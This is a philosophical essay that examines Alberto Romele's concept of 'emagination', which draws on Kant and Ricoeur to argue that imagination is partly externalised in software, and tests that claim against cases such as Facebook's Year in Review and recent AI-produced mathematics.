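# Alberto Romele's concept of emagination: imagination shared between people and software

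## Imagination in Kant and Ricoeur, and where Romele's word comes from

Emagination is a concept in the philosophy of technology. Alberto Romele, an Italian philosopher who works on digital media, coined the word for the imagination he finds in digital technologies. He means productive imagination, a term that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Productive imagination gives unity and meaning to what the senses deliver, rather than only recalling images of things seen before. Romele uses the concept to claim that human imagination takes place partly in technologies and that software works in a way analogous to human imagination.

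Romele (2017) introduced the word "emagination" to readers of the philosophy journal Techné in *Imaginative Machines*, which the journal printed in 2018. He then used the word as the title of the second part of his book *Digital Hermeneutics* (2019). Hermeneutics is the philosophy of interpretation; digital hermeneutics applies it to digital technologies and asks whether they interpret too. Romele's *L'ermeneutica digitale si dice in molti modi* (2022), published in a journal of law and social theory, gives an overview in Italian. According to a short biography, CEPS's *Alberto Romele*, he took his doctorate at Verona and did postdoctoral research at the Fonds Ricoeur in Paris. The Fonds is named after the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005), and the concept of emagination builds mostly on his theory of narrative.

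Romele misspells "imagination" deliberately. In the overview, he compares "emagination" to "différance", the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's deliberate misspelling of "différence". The two French words sound identical, so the difference shows only in writing, and Derrida used this to challenge Western philosophy's habit of ranking speech above writing. Romele uses his misspelling to challenge the beliefs that human imagination is only "in our head" and that superior imagination and creativity set people apart from machines. D'Alessandris (2020), in the review *Alberto Romele, Digital Hermeneutics*, writes "e-magination", which resembles "e-mail", but Romele uses no hyphen and explains the spelling by reference to Derrida.

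He also meant the word as a reply to the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, who had argued that digital technologies are new more in how much they record than in how they let people communicate. In 2017, Romele answered that these technologies concern imagination and not memory. He softened the contrast in *From Registration to Emagination* (2018), which describes emagination as a property that emerges from recording.

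### Kant's third thing

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant divides knowledge between two capacities. Sensibility receives what the senses deliver, and understanding judges it using concepts. This division creates a problem because sensations and concepts are completely different in kind.

Suppose a ball flies across a garden and a window breaks. An observer sees a moving white patch and some splinters, hears a crash, and judges at once that the ball broke the window, though no one can see or hear the causation itself. The concept of a cause includes nothing about balls or glass, and applies just as well to a frost that kills tomatoes. How, then, can we apply this concept to what we see and hear?

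Kant answers that there must be a "third thing", akin to both the concept and the appearance, which he calls a schema. The schema for cause is the rule that an event of the second kind always follows an event of the first kind. This rule is general, like the concept, but it concerns order in time, which is part of what the watcher lives through, like the sensations. Kant calls the procedure of using schemas "schematism" and assigns it to the productive imagination. He thought it would be hard to discover how schematism works, and called it "an art concealed in the depth of the human soul" (A141/B181 in the standard page numbering).

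Imagination in this sense takes part in every ordinary perception, so it has little to do with daydreaming. Ricoeur taught a course on imagination at the University of Chicago in 1975. Taylor (2006), in *Ricoeur's Philosophy of Imagination*, worked from recordings of the lectures, which were published as a book in 2024. By Taylor's account, Ricoeur credited Kant with making imagination an ingredient of perception instead of an alternative to it. But Piercey (2025), in the review *Paul Ricoeur. Lectures on Imagination*, also quotes Ricoeur's complaint that in Kant's account the problem of objectivity had "swallowed up" the problem of imagination. Kant's first *Critique* explains how we recognise objects that already exist, and he left creative power to his later theory of art.

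### Ricoeur moves the joining outside

Ricoeur keeps the task Kant gave imagination, joining what we receive with what we think, but locates it in symbols, metaphors and narratives, which people can hear, write down and argue over. Romele describes the result as an externalised, semioticised and historicised Kant. The schema is now in signs instead of the soul, and because signs have a history, it can differ from one age to another, whereas Kant supposed one schematism for every human mind.

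Over the years Ricoeur moved from the word (symbol) to the sentence (metaphor) to the whole text (narrative). His debt to Kant shows most clearly in his work on narrative, where Wood, in *On Paul Ricoeur*, remarks that he finds Kant's schematism "writ large". In the second volume of *Time and Narrative*, Ricoeur calls shaping a story an operation of the productive imagination in Kant's sense. His other model is Aristotle's *Poetics*, which explains tragedy through mimesis (the imitation of action) and mythos (the plot). Ricoeur turns mythos into "emplotment", the arranging of scattered events into one coherent story, and divides mimesis into three steps: prefiguration, configuration and refiguration.

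Suppose a woman named Marta leaves nursing at forty and opens a bakery. Her actions can already be understood as parts of a story before anyone tells it, which Ricoeur calls prefiguration. When she lays an envelope on her manager's desk, a colleague sees a resignation and not just an arm moving. The colleague also knows the rules that give the envelope its force, and understands that one thing is ending and another is starting. In *Architecture and Narrativity* (2016), the English version of a talk on building, Ricoeur also places everyday conversation at this stage, where a person who wants a friend to know who they are begins with a little story.

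Configuration starts when Marta writes it all down. She has two years of night shifts, her father's recipe book, and a flood that emptied the corner shop and lowered its rent. Some of these are causes, some are her reasons, and the flood is luck. She leaves out most of what happened and orders the rest so that the nurse of the first page becomes the baker of the last. Ricoeur calls this emplotment, a "synthesis of the heterogeneous". In his terms it is also a discordant concordance, because the story holds together even though the flood still comes as a surprise. The parallel with Kant is fairly exact. Events take the place of sensations, and the plot brings them under a pattern, such as the late vocation, that also fits other lives.

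When somebody reads the story, it can change how they see their own world, which Ricoeur calls refiguration. A cousin who dislikes his own job may see his last ten years differently, or the story may only irritate him. Ricoeur allows for everything from captive reading to angry rejection. Romele adds that good stories also have consequences their authors never intended, so Marta may come to judge her own choice by what she wrote. Her next actions are then material for another story.

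Ricoeur holds that part of a person's identity comes from such stories. But the same events could also be told as a story in which Marta abandons a ward that needed her, so an identity made of stories is somewhat unstable. Wood notes that Ricoeur accepted this as a limitation of his theory, not a refutation.

The manuscript of Romele's article wrongly places the threefold mimesis in the last volume of *Time and Narrative*. Ricoeur sets it out in the chapter "Threefold Mimesis", which begins on page 52 of *Time and narrative, Vol. 1*. Romele's page references (54, 66 and 71) fit that chapter, and the contents of Ricoeur's *Time and narrative, Vol. 3* (1990) list nothing similar. The error doesn't affect Romele's argument.

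### Can anyone imagine something wholly new?

If imagination arranges what it finds, how much novelty can it produce? Ricoeur debated this in 1985 on the radio channel France Culture with Cornelius Castoriadis, a philosopher who held that societies create their own institutions through imagination. Castoriadis granted that people always start from a settled context and modify existing rules, but he said that they also lay down new ones and that their autonomy consists in doing so. For Ricoeur, "the idea of an absolute novelty is inconceivable" (Romele's translation). He thought that we unsettle an existing order to settle it differently, so we move from one form to another, "never from the formless to the form".

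Romele calls this a golden mean between reproductive and creative imagination. He places it between David Hume, for whom an image is a weakened trace of something once present to the senses, and Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom imagination turns to what is absent or unreal. Romele concludes from Ricoeur's position that to imagine is to reorganise elements that already exist.

The Chicago lectures complicate both halves of this. Ricoeur did not think Sartre had got away from copying. Sartre's example is the image of his friend Peter, who is away in Berlin, and Taylor reports Ricoeur's objection that this is still an image of a real man. More importantly, "reorganise" is too weak a word for what Ricoeur claimed in 1975. He was looking for images without an original, such as the utopia, a "nowhere" that can show people a reality they had not considered possible. He rejected the Romantic idea of creation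 from nothing and insisted that imagination must work on existing categories to get beyond them, but in the lectures he emphasised the getting beyond.

In the 1980s Ricoeur became more cautious about imagination. Taylor, who introduces the published lectures, regrets the change. Piercey defends it, writing that without the constraints of prefiguration and refiguration, imagination is "playing tennis without a net". The radio debate dates from the same years as *Time and Narrative*, so Romele is drawing on the later, more modest Ricoeur. He reads the later Ricoeur accurately, but the Ricoeur of the 1975 lectures would have conceded less to recombination.

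### Was language Ricoeur's only medium?

Romele adopted this theory but criticized the whole tradition behind it. In the 2022 overview, Romele credits hermeneutics with treating language as more than a neutral channel between speaker and world, but faults it for making language the only mediator of meaning, or at least the model for every other. His main example is Ricoeur, who paid more attention than others in the tradition to things outside the mind, such as signs, texts and writing, but in Romele's view never really dealt with the material that carries them. Evink, who reviewed the book, reports that Romele calls this an "idealism of matter", and that he first intended to dismantle Ricoeur's hermeneutics but later decided to renew it.

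The overview gives narrative identity as the example. For Ricoeur, a life story is linear, with a beginning and an end, and is told in a single medium, the printed book. Romele prefers the account of the Dutch philosopher Jos de Mul, who sees the web as a database that holds an indefinite number of possible stories, in images and sound as well as writing.

Ricoeur's own texts do not support the stronger charge that language was his only mediator. The lectures treat painting at length. Ricoeur argued there that the Impressionists, faced with photography, stopped competing over accurate likeness and instead made visible the fleeting character of what we see. He also claimed that Piet Mondrian's paintings, the best known of which show no recognisable object, disclose something about reality. In the talk on building, Ricoeur gives more attention to physical material. He says an architect makes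 a "spatial synthesis of the heterogeneous" out of units of space, massive forms and boundary surfaces, and the result lasts because the material lasts. He also discusses ruins and the rebuilding of Dresden. Romele cited the French text of this talk in 2017, when he conceded that Ricoeur did not in principle exclude a schematism outside language. Romele's harsher verdict of 2022 fits the evidence less well.

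It is much harder to deny that language remained Ricoeur's model. He describes Impressionism as a new "alphabet" of colours. In the talk on building, he lists the features of literary narrative and then looks for the equivalent of each in architecture. For example, towns have intertextuality, and their inhabitants reread them. He also says there that even the most fragmented modern novel keeps a certain unity, if only because it has a first and a last page. This is close to the printed-book assumption that Romele attributes to him. In *The Living Imagination in Theatre*, Hentschel (2025) similarly finds that when Ricoeur discusses Aristotle on drama, he attends to narrative structure and leaves out acting and performance.

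One of Romele's arguments for a more material reading of Ricoeur is weak for the same reason. Ricoeur compared metaphor with scientific models, and Romele points out that the philosopher Max Black, whose classification Ricoeur used, included physical objects such as a model ship. But Black ranked models by how abstract they are and put the ship at the bottom, as Romele concedes in a note. The example that Taylor reports from the lectures is at the top of the ranking. It is James Clerk Maxwell's description of an electrical field as an imaginary incompressible fluid, which nobody could build.

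Romele needs the schematism to be possible in materials other than language, and Ricoeur's talk on building is a precedent for that. But the talk does not fully support extending the idea to software, because in Ricoeur's account an architect configures the building and the inhabitants reread it, while the stone holds the arrangement and makes it durable.

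## The two claims: imagination takes place in technology, and software works like imagination

The concept of emagination combines the claim that people imagine partly in technologies (externalisation) with the claim that software works like imagination (the analogy). It depends on the fact that software, unlike the stone of a building, can go on arranging things by itself. Romele treats the two claims as complementary, but they are logically independent, so each needs its own argument. Somebody can imagine in a diary even though the diary itself imagines nothing, and a computer that nobody ever used could in principle work like an imagination.

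### Imagination outside the head

The argument for externalisation starts from Ricoeur, who moved the schematism into signs and stories. Because signs need something to carry them, Romele holds that imagination always depends, "sometimes partially, sometimes entirely", on the technologies people have. People now write, film, sort and look things up largely with software, so he concludes that much of the schematism takes place in software.

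The weak step is the one from "depends on" to "takes place in". Imagination could depend on technology without taking place in it, just as a novelist may depend on coffee to write. To support this step, Romele draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who ask in "The Extended Mind" (1998) where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, since he always has it with him and trusts it without checking. So if Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, Otto also believed it before he looked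 it up, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

Critics reply that a tool can be tightly connected to a mental process without being part of it. Romele objects instead that Otto and his notebook are unequal, because everything in the notebook depends on Otto's lucid moments. Besides, a stored address is an example of memory, so it shows little about imagination.

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler extends the argument from memory to imagination. He starts from Edmund Husserl's analysis of a melody. To hear a melody and not just single notes, a listener must hold on to the note that has just gone, which Stiegler calls primary retention. Remembering the tune the next day is secondary retention. Stiegler adds tertiary retention, the memory held in artefacts such as recordings, books and monuments. *Phantasy, Technology, Critique* (Oraldi, 2024) explains why Stiegler thinks these artefacts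 affect perception itself. Recording makes it possible to hear exactly the same notes twice, yet the second hearing differs from the first. The listener must therefore retain only some of what sounds, and earlier hearings influence what is retained.

Stiegler reads Kant in the same way. Kant thought that knowledge requires a single, unified consciousness, and Stiegler replies that Kant's own consciousness became unified as he wrote his books. For Stiegler, imagination also relies on books, films and other artefacts, and he even says that "there can be no mental image without an objective image". The melody example doesn't support so strong a claim. Recordings may shape what people retain, but it doesn't follow that nobody could picture anything without them.

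If imagination relies on artefacts, the people who make the artefacts have some power over it. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno complained in the 1940s that the film industry had taken over Kant's schematism and was supplying it to customers ready-made. According to Oraldi, Stiegler answers that industry could do this only because schematism had relied on technology from the start. Romele also rejects Horkheimer and Adorno's view that technology is alienating in itself, though he agrees that others can control an imagination located in technology.

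Oraldi points out that none of this requires machines that imagine. He thinks Stiegler's position fits better with what the philosopher Yuk Hui calls "tertiary protention". Protention is Husserl's word for the anticipation of the next note in a melody. Hui applies it to algorithms that partly take over people's anticipations, as when a shop's website suggests a purchase before the customer has thought of it. Customers' responses affect later suggestions, so human projection remains central to the account.

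Romele goes further than Stiegler or Clark and Chalmers by arguing that, with software, the artefact carries out the synthesis itself, "actively and autonomously". He says that a device that only stores things belongs to memory, while one that also processes what it stores has entered the field of productive imagination. Otto's paper notebook would be a memory, but an app that grouped his entries under "places to visit" would be doing some imagining. This test is very generous, since a pocket calculator with a memory key would pass it. Only some kinds of processing can be relevant, and Romele needs the analogy between software and imagination to say which.

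### Databases, algorithms and Kant's sentence

Romele looks in software for both parts of Ricoeur's theory, mimesis and mythos. Mimesis requires a representation that first takes distance from the world and then affects it. In his book, Romele argues that digital technologies always begin with this distance, because they turn things into signs that have no fixed meaning and that machines manipulate by mechanical rules. Even a cow needs a numerical address before it can be part of the "internet of things". To show how software then affects the world, Romele borrows the media scholar Marianne van den Boomen's example of a computer desktop icon. A person reads the icon as "mail" or "file", but it also points to code, so clicking it makes something happen.

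For mythos, the plot, Romele relies on the media theorist Lev Manovich. In *Software Takes Command* (2013), Manovich defines a medium in software as algorithms plus a data structure. A digital photograph, for example, is a grid of colour values plus the operations that crop, blur or brighten it. Manovich compares data structures to nouns and algorithms to verbs. Romele compares databases to Kant's concept of sensibility and algorithms to Kant's concept of understanding. Kant wrote that "thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind". Romele's version is "algorithms without database are empty, database without algorithms are blind".

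On this mapping, productive imagination corresponds to what Romele calls the articulation of the two components, the way they work together. His basic example is sorting. Someone with four thousand photographs on a phone sees no order in them until the software sorts them by date and groups them by place. The person can then see, for example, a week in Lisbon from the first day to the last.

In borrowing Manovich's formula, Romele wrongly uses "data structure" and "database" interchangeably. The formula refers to a data structure, which is a format such as a list or a grid, and therefore already a kind of order, whereas a database is a collection of contents. Kant's theory can partly accommodate this, because Kant holds that sensibility has its own forms, space and time, so nothing reaches the understanding wholly unordered. The position of a pixel and the date of a photograph correspond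 fairly well to those forms.

The mapping has a bigger problem with the "third thing". Dates and sorting rules don't differ in kind as sensations and concepts do, since a programmer has already put the dates into a form to which the rule applies. In ordinary software, people have solved the problem of schematism before the program runs. The problem comes up in software that learns to recognise things. One of Kant's own examples is the concept of a dog, whose schema is a rule for outlining a four-footed animal in general rather than any particular dog. An image classifier has a similar task, because it must assign the one label "dog" to many different arrangements of pixels. The analogy therefore suits machine learning better than sorting.

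In 2017 Romele wrote that algorithms give data a "spatiotemporal coherence", but in the 2022 overview he calls this coherence more spatial than temporal. The revision weakens his comparison of software with schematism and narrative, because time seemed to be what all three had in common. Kant's schemas are rules about time, and Ricoeur's plots give shape to time.

Manovich had once contrasted databases with narratives because a narrative is linear, while users can search a database in any order. Romele answers that social media have brought the two together, because a feed presents its contents in an order that has meaning for the user. He concedes that time in a feed differs from time in a classic narrative. A feed has no end, and by 2016 Twitter was showing first the posts it expected a user to care about most, so the order depended more on interest than on chronology.

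### Year in Review

Facebook's Year in Review is a better example for Romele because it has a beginning and an end. The feature collected a user's photographs from the past twelve months into an album. Suppose that Marta, the nurse who opened a bakery, posts pictures of her last shift, the flooded shop and her first loaves. Each post has a date, and her friends add likes and comments. This is prefiguration, since the posts are already signs of what she did, in a form that suits retelling. In December the software selects some of the posts and puts them in order, which is configuration. When Marta looks at the album, she may see for the first time that this was the year of the bakery, or wonder why the flood is missing. Either reaction is refiguration. If she shares the album, the comments on it are material for the next album.

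A contributor to the sociology site The Society Pages, who didn't know how the algorithms worked, tried the feature out of curiosity about what would count as "my year". That is a natural question about an album that somebody has composed. D'Alessandris reports that Romele's book describes a double mimesis, one by the designer and one by the reader. On this account, people do some of the composing. People at Facebook decided what an album should look like and what tone it should have.

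The default caption for the albums was "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part of it." This tone caused the best-known failure, in December 2014, when Facebook showed the web designer Eric Meyer pictures of his daughter Rebecca, who had died that year. Meyer called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty" on his blog, and Facebook apologised.

The case supports one part of the analogy, because the album affected the person who saw it in a way its makers never intended. But it counts against the comparison with emplotment. A parent telling the story of that year would tell it as the year in which Rebecca died and relate every other event to her death. The album put pictures in sequence inside the same frame for everybody. Romele mentions the case only in a note, where he adds that Facebook seemed by 2015 to have improved the algorithm so that it filtered out bad memories. That was kinder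 to users, but it took the feature further from Ricoeur's discordant concordance, which would make the flood or the death part of the story rather than remove it.

Evink finds the analogy with narrative less convincing than other parts of the book. He observes that Romele suggests a parallel between data and the events of a story without explaining it, then weakens it a few pages later by saying that data mining relies on correlations instead of plots. Evink prefers to say that digital imagination differs from human imagination and outperforms it in several respects. Year in Review supports his claim that the two differ. It could go through far more photographs than Marta would have patience for, but it could not connect one with another as cause, reason or bad luck.

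### Imaginative at first sight

Romele knows that the feature is mechanical, but he argues that it can still be imaginative at a certain "level of abstraction", a term from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer considers. A car's buyer, mechanic and insurer consider different things about it, and none of them is mistaken. Floridi and Sanders (2004) call something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a thing meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction.

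Floridi and Sanders use the example of MENACE, a matchbox machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie designed in the early 1960s. Each box represents a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a win, the operator adds beads of the winning colours to the boxes, and after a loss, removes the losing beads. Someone who watches a single game sees random moves, and someone who reads the instructions sees a fixed procedure. But over a whole tournament MENACE improves, and at that level Floridi and Sanders count it as an agent.

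Romele applies this to Year in Review. The first time people use it, they will probably have the impression of an authentic emplotment, but with repeated use they notice that it is deterministic. In the 2022 overview, Romele says the same of Facebook's year-end videos. At first, a video seemed made just for the viewer, but viewers noticed the mechanism after seeing more videos and talking with friends.

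The comparison with MENACE works against Romele's argument. MENACE looks more like an agent over many games than in one, because it learns, but Year in Review looks less like an agent once the observer has seen many albums, because they all follow the same pattern. So the feature fails Floridi and Sanders's test at the level where MENACE passes. The first-time user was impressed partly because they had seen only one album.

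Romele has two replies to the objection that software is deterministic. The first is that users seldom have access to the code, and with complex learning algorithms even the programmers often can't say why a particular result came out. The second is that there may be a level at which supposedly free human choices look just as determined. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that software can imagine merely for that reason, but it gives no positive reason for thinking that the album was a work of imagination. Romele also wonders whether people get used to such videos and still have authentic feelings about them while knowing they are automatic, and he suggests studying this empirically.

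### Are data like sensations?

Kant's sensibility receives whatever affects the senses, whereas a database contains what somebody chose to record. Romele himself makes this point in his book when he discusses digital research methods. As Evink reports, he takes up the geographer Rob Kitchin's suggestion that data (Latin for "things given") would be better called "capta" (things taken), since people obtain them by observing, computing and recording. If Marta took no photographs on the ward, her album won't show her night shifts, whatever the algorithm does.

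Labels make the mismatch worse, because a label is already a concept. Kerruish, in *Multimodal generative AI*, describes how the datasets behind image generators usually pair images with text, and calls the result a "dumb synaesthesia" that cements the relations between words and pictures. When a model learns from a photograph captioned "dog", a person has already joined the sensation to the concept. The software extends this to new photographs, but it starts from schematism that people have done.

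Romele could answer that people start from there too. Children learn the word "dog" from adults who point at dogs, and Ricoeur's schemas are historical, so nobody begins with bare sensations. This defends the comparison with Ricoeur well, but not the comparison with Kant. The rewritten sentence is memorable, but it is the weaker half of the analogy because a database resembles Ricoeur's prefigured action much more than Kant's sensibility.

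Language models raise a different difficulty. In training, software repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The finished model can name the capital of Australia without consulting the training texts or looking up Canberra in a table. What it learned is in the weights, which belong on both sides of Romele's division between data and algorithms. They are data, a very large file of numbers, but they also determine how the model processes each prompt, which is the role he gives to algorithms.

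One could redraw the mapping, with the prompt as sensibility and the weights as understanding. This would arguably be closer to Kant, since the weights apply general patterns to a particular input, but it would give up Manovich's formula, from which Romele derived the mapping. The original mapping still fits systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. Romele mentions ChatGPT in a note to the 2022 overview, as fulfilling the promise of automated journalism, but does not change the mapping.

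### Only an analogy?

*(Un)Recovering Lost Futures*, an essay that discusses text-to-image generators, treats it as almost inevitable to ask whether AI embodies an artificial imagination of its own. Kerruish (2025), in *Technical imagining*, rejects the premise of that question, calling the analogy between generative machine learning and the human mind a myth. Kerruish's alternative keeps something close to externalisation and draws on Stiegler and Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology whom Romele also uses. In this account, a person imagines by engaging with a model's outputs bodily, emotionally and through symbols, and by connecting them to their cultural and political surroundings. This is easier with generated pictures, which people can relate to established traditions of visual culture, than with chatbots, which are less familiar and give an impression of social agency.

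Romele anticipated this kind of objection. He quotes the philosopher Alva Noë's remark that computers can no more think on their own than hammers can pound in nails on their own, and he says that comparing software to imagination is legitimate only as an analogy. He uses software as a "material metaphor" for a human faculty that Kant found obscure. In the 2022 overview, he says that a computer, strictly speaking, only carries electric current, to which people assign the values 0 and 1. The metaphor is useful if software is easier to understand than imagination. That is true of a sorting routine, but hardly of the learning algorithms that Romele himself describes as inscrutable.

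Romele sometimes goes beyond the analogy. The same article says that humans and certain machines "share the intrinsic capacity of productive imagination" and therefore belong in one framework of agency. This claim is stronger because it requires both to imagine, while an analogy can hold even if only one does. Kerruish's criticism applies fully to the stronger claim. The analogy can still hold as a claim about similar structure, but then it doesn't support the common framework of agency.

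In a note thanking an anonymous reviewer, Romele admits that he has not considered whether feelings, emotions and moods make an insurmountable difference between people and machines. This omission matters for emplotment because a narrator relies heavily on feelings to judge which events are important and in what way. Software that ranks photographs by likes and comments has only a crude substitute, since many friends respond to both a child's birthday and her death.

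## Whether machines, or people, create anything new

People who deny that software can imagine often mean that it can't create anything new. Romele responds that human imagination is less creative than people claim. In the 2022 overview, he says he has criticised human imagination rather than praised the digital kind. If people only rearrange what they find, a machine that does the same may lack nothing essential.

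### The bricoleur and the engineer

Kant gave imagination more freedom in his third *Critique*, the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In the first *Critique*, imagination works under concepts, as when somebody judges that a ball broke a window. When we find something beautiful, no concept guides imagination, and Kant says that it is in "free play" with understanding. Someone who admires frost on a window sees order in it without knowing a rule that accounts for the pattern. An artist of genius goes further and produces what Kant calls aesthetic ideas, images that prompt more thought than any concept can capture. One of his examples is Jupiter's eagle with lightning in its claws, which suggests more about majesty than a definition could.

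Romele calls the imagination in the first *Critique* productive and the imagination of the genius creative. He matches them to the bricoleur and the engineer, two figures from *The Savage Mind* (1962) by the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Lévi-Strauss wondered why technical progress stalled for thousands of years after Neolithic people had invented pottery, weaving and farming. He concluded that there are two kinds of scientific thinking, one close to perception and imagination and the other further from them. His modern example of the first is the bricoleur, a handyman who makes do with whatever is already in the workshop, whereas the engineer obtains materials and tools designed for the project.

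Romele thinks of his father's garage, which has no room for the car but holds an old moped, a medical encyclopedia, walking boots and tools for almost any repair. Romele says that he can't even hang a picture, but that he does with words and thoughts what his father does with things.

Derrida objected that a true engineer would have to construct an entire language, both syntax and vocabulary. Nobody is the absolute origin of their own speech, so he called the engineer a myth and the idea of one "theological". Romele agrees and concludes that "we have never been engineers", which Evink notes is also the title of a chapter in Romele's book. For Romele, what we call novelty is a minimal deviation between one recombination and the next.

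Derrida's argument works against an engineer who starts from nothing, but Lévi-Strauss's engineer only tries to go beyond the limits of a particular civilisation. A person who designs a hinge for an odd-sized door does something that a person who adapts an old hinge does not, even though both learned to speak from their parents.

Kant's genius doesn't start from nothing either. Kant writes that imagination creates "another nature" out of material that the real one supplies. In the same sentence, he calls this imagination productive, the word Romele reserves for the humbler kind. Eagles and lightning were both familiar before anyone put them together. According to Kant, the genius adds a new rule that other artists can learn from. Romele's contrast leaves out this middle position between creation from nothing and mere rearrangement.

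### A president, a pope and a meteorite

Romele uses an invented example from 2018 to explain why art seems full of novelty if nobody creates anything new. A gallery shows a wax sculpture of Donald Trump, then president, lying on a red carpet among shards of glass after a meteorite has struck him. Alice follows politics and knows little about art. She has read that Trump wanted a transparent border wall, so that sacks of drugs thrown over it wouldn't hit people on the other side. The glass and the meteorite remind her of the wall and the sacks, and she enjoys the work as satire.

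Her friend Arturo has given up on politics and studies art history. In Paris he saw *La Nona Ora* by the Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan, a life-size sculpture of Pope John Paul II struck by a meteorite. Like the Trump sculpture, it includes a red carpet and broken glass. Arturo considers the Trump sculpture a bad imitation and thinks its artist could at least have replaced the meteorite with a sack of drugs and the carpet with desert soil.

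Romele takes the theory behind this from the American philosopher Arthur Danto, who held that interpretation makes an object a work of art, within limits set by art history and theory. Danto imagined a row of identical red rectangles that are different works because each expresses a different idea. In Romele's version of the thesis, the more we know about art, the more we see that works are recombinations, and the less we are under the illusion that any of them is purely new.

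The example shows that Alice's impression depends on what she knows. But her impression is wrong, since Cattelan's pope was on display in 1999. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between what is new to a particular person and what is new in history, and only the first varies with the observer. Arturo's knowledge corrects a mistake about historical novelty, and it could also show him that another work had no precedent.

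Romele partly concedes that recombination can create something new when he says that experts are better at telling innovative recombinations from repetitive ones. Danto's red rectangles also suggest this. They have the same parts in the same arrangement, so something other than the arrangement must make one of them a new work. A visitor who knew no art history would see only red paint and miss the novelty that the expert sees.

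### Monsters with a million parts

Romele's second example, which is about machines, is *Gua-Le-Ni*, a video game by Stefano Gualeni. It draws on Hume's theory that the mind builds complex ideas out of simple ones. In the game, a bestiary lies open on the desk of an old British taxonomist, and monsters made of parts of real animals walk across the page. The player must identify each monster's parts and their order before it walks off the edge.

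The game had about thirty combinations. Romele asks the reader to imagine millions, with parts as small as the pixels of a phone camera. Nobody could play this version, because nobody could pick out the parts, and the monsters would look entirely new. To answer the objection that random pixels would produce only chaos, he adds a learning algorithm trained on pictures of creatures. The algorithm would produce animals that resembled those we know without copying any of them, and we would have no sense of the mechanism behind them. Romele doubts that people can do better. He suggests that our own monsters never get far from the human form or from what we have already seen on Earth.

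This is a fair description of how an image generator can impress people, and Romele had the idea before such software was widely available. But the meaning of "recombination" changes when the parts get smaller. In the original game, the parts are wings, beaks and hooves, so it is informative to say that a monster contains nothing else. Once the parts are pixels, every possible digital picture is a recombination, including a picture of an animal unlike any that ever lived. By the same standard, every English novel is a recombination of letters and punctuation.

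Calling a new picture a recombination of pixels explains little about how someone managed to make it. A grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, allows 2<sup>10,000</sup> pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static, so someone who draws a convincing new animal on that grid has found one of the rare exceptions. Romele's example includes a learning algorithm because shuffling pixels can't do this.

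So his thesis is informative but doubtful if the parts are large, and true but nearly trivial if they are small. To use it against human creativity, he needs it to hold for large parts, but the modified game supports it only for small ones.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for novelty because mathematicians keep a careful record of what they have proved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers by one of its models on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%.

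On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, working with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that within a few months, AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems.

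The objection that this is just a fast search through existing possibilities best fits counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues count only 78 of those among the 372 results. A program may find a counterexample by trying many candidates, since a single object with the right properties refutes a general claim. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees "clever new ideas" in the October papers and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do new things with them.

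The mathematician Roman Sauer had an experience much like Arturo's. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The model used the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in its solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and calls the proofs "deeply creative", although on Romele's view of expertise, recognising the borrowed part should have made them look less new. A person who knows a trick well can also judge how surprising it is to see it work elsewhere.

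These results don't refute Romele, because his thesis covers people too. Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again, and such a stock of tricks is much like a bricoleur's workshop. A Lean proof is an arrangement of axioms, definitions and rules of inference, but so is any proof in Euclid once somebody writes it out in full. The results do count against the claim that machines recombine while people create. They also make the word "recombination" less useful for teaching modesty, because if proving the Riemann hypothesis is recombination, then recombination can be as impressive as anything people have called creative.

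Romele can't reply, as a follower of Kant might, that mathematics is the wrong test. Kant denied that even Newton was a genius, because Newton could show others every step he had taken, whereas Homer could not have explained where his ideas came from. By that standard, a Lean proof, in which every step is explicit, is the opposite of a work of genius. Romele, however, rejects a sharp division between the imagination of science and that of poetry, citing architecture and industrial design as fields that belong to both. He also uses Newton as an example of a creator who depended on a large network of other scientists.

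### Romele's undetermined answer

Romele responds to the question of whether machines imagine by asking whether people do. People don't imagine if that means creating from nothing, but they do, at least sometimes, if it means reproducing and recombining, and then certain machines may as well. He concludes that the answer must remain "undetermined", because it depends on who is observing and because our ways of understanding and practising imagination change as machines do.

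The middle position, a new rule made from old material, would give a more definite test. Kant thought works of genius were exemplary, meaning that others could learn from them without merely copying. If mathematicians apply methods from the October papers to their own problems, the model will have met something close to this standard. Aaronson expects that they could, but absorbing hundreds of papers takes time.

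Much of Romele's discussion dates from 2018, when his examples were automated news reports and the trailer for the science-fiction film *Morgan*. IBM's Watson system chose shots for the trailer, and a human editor assembled them. Romele wrote that it was only a matter of time before AI designed whole cultural products. In a 2022 footnote on ChatGPT, he added that such systems also produce computer code, images and sound, but he did not change his answer about imagination.

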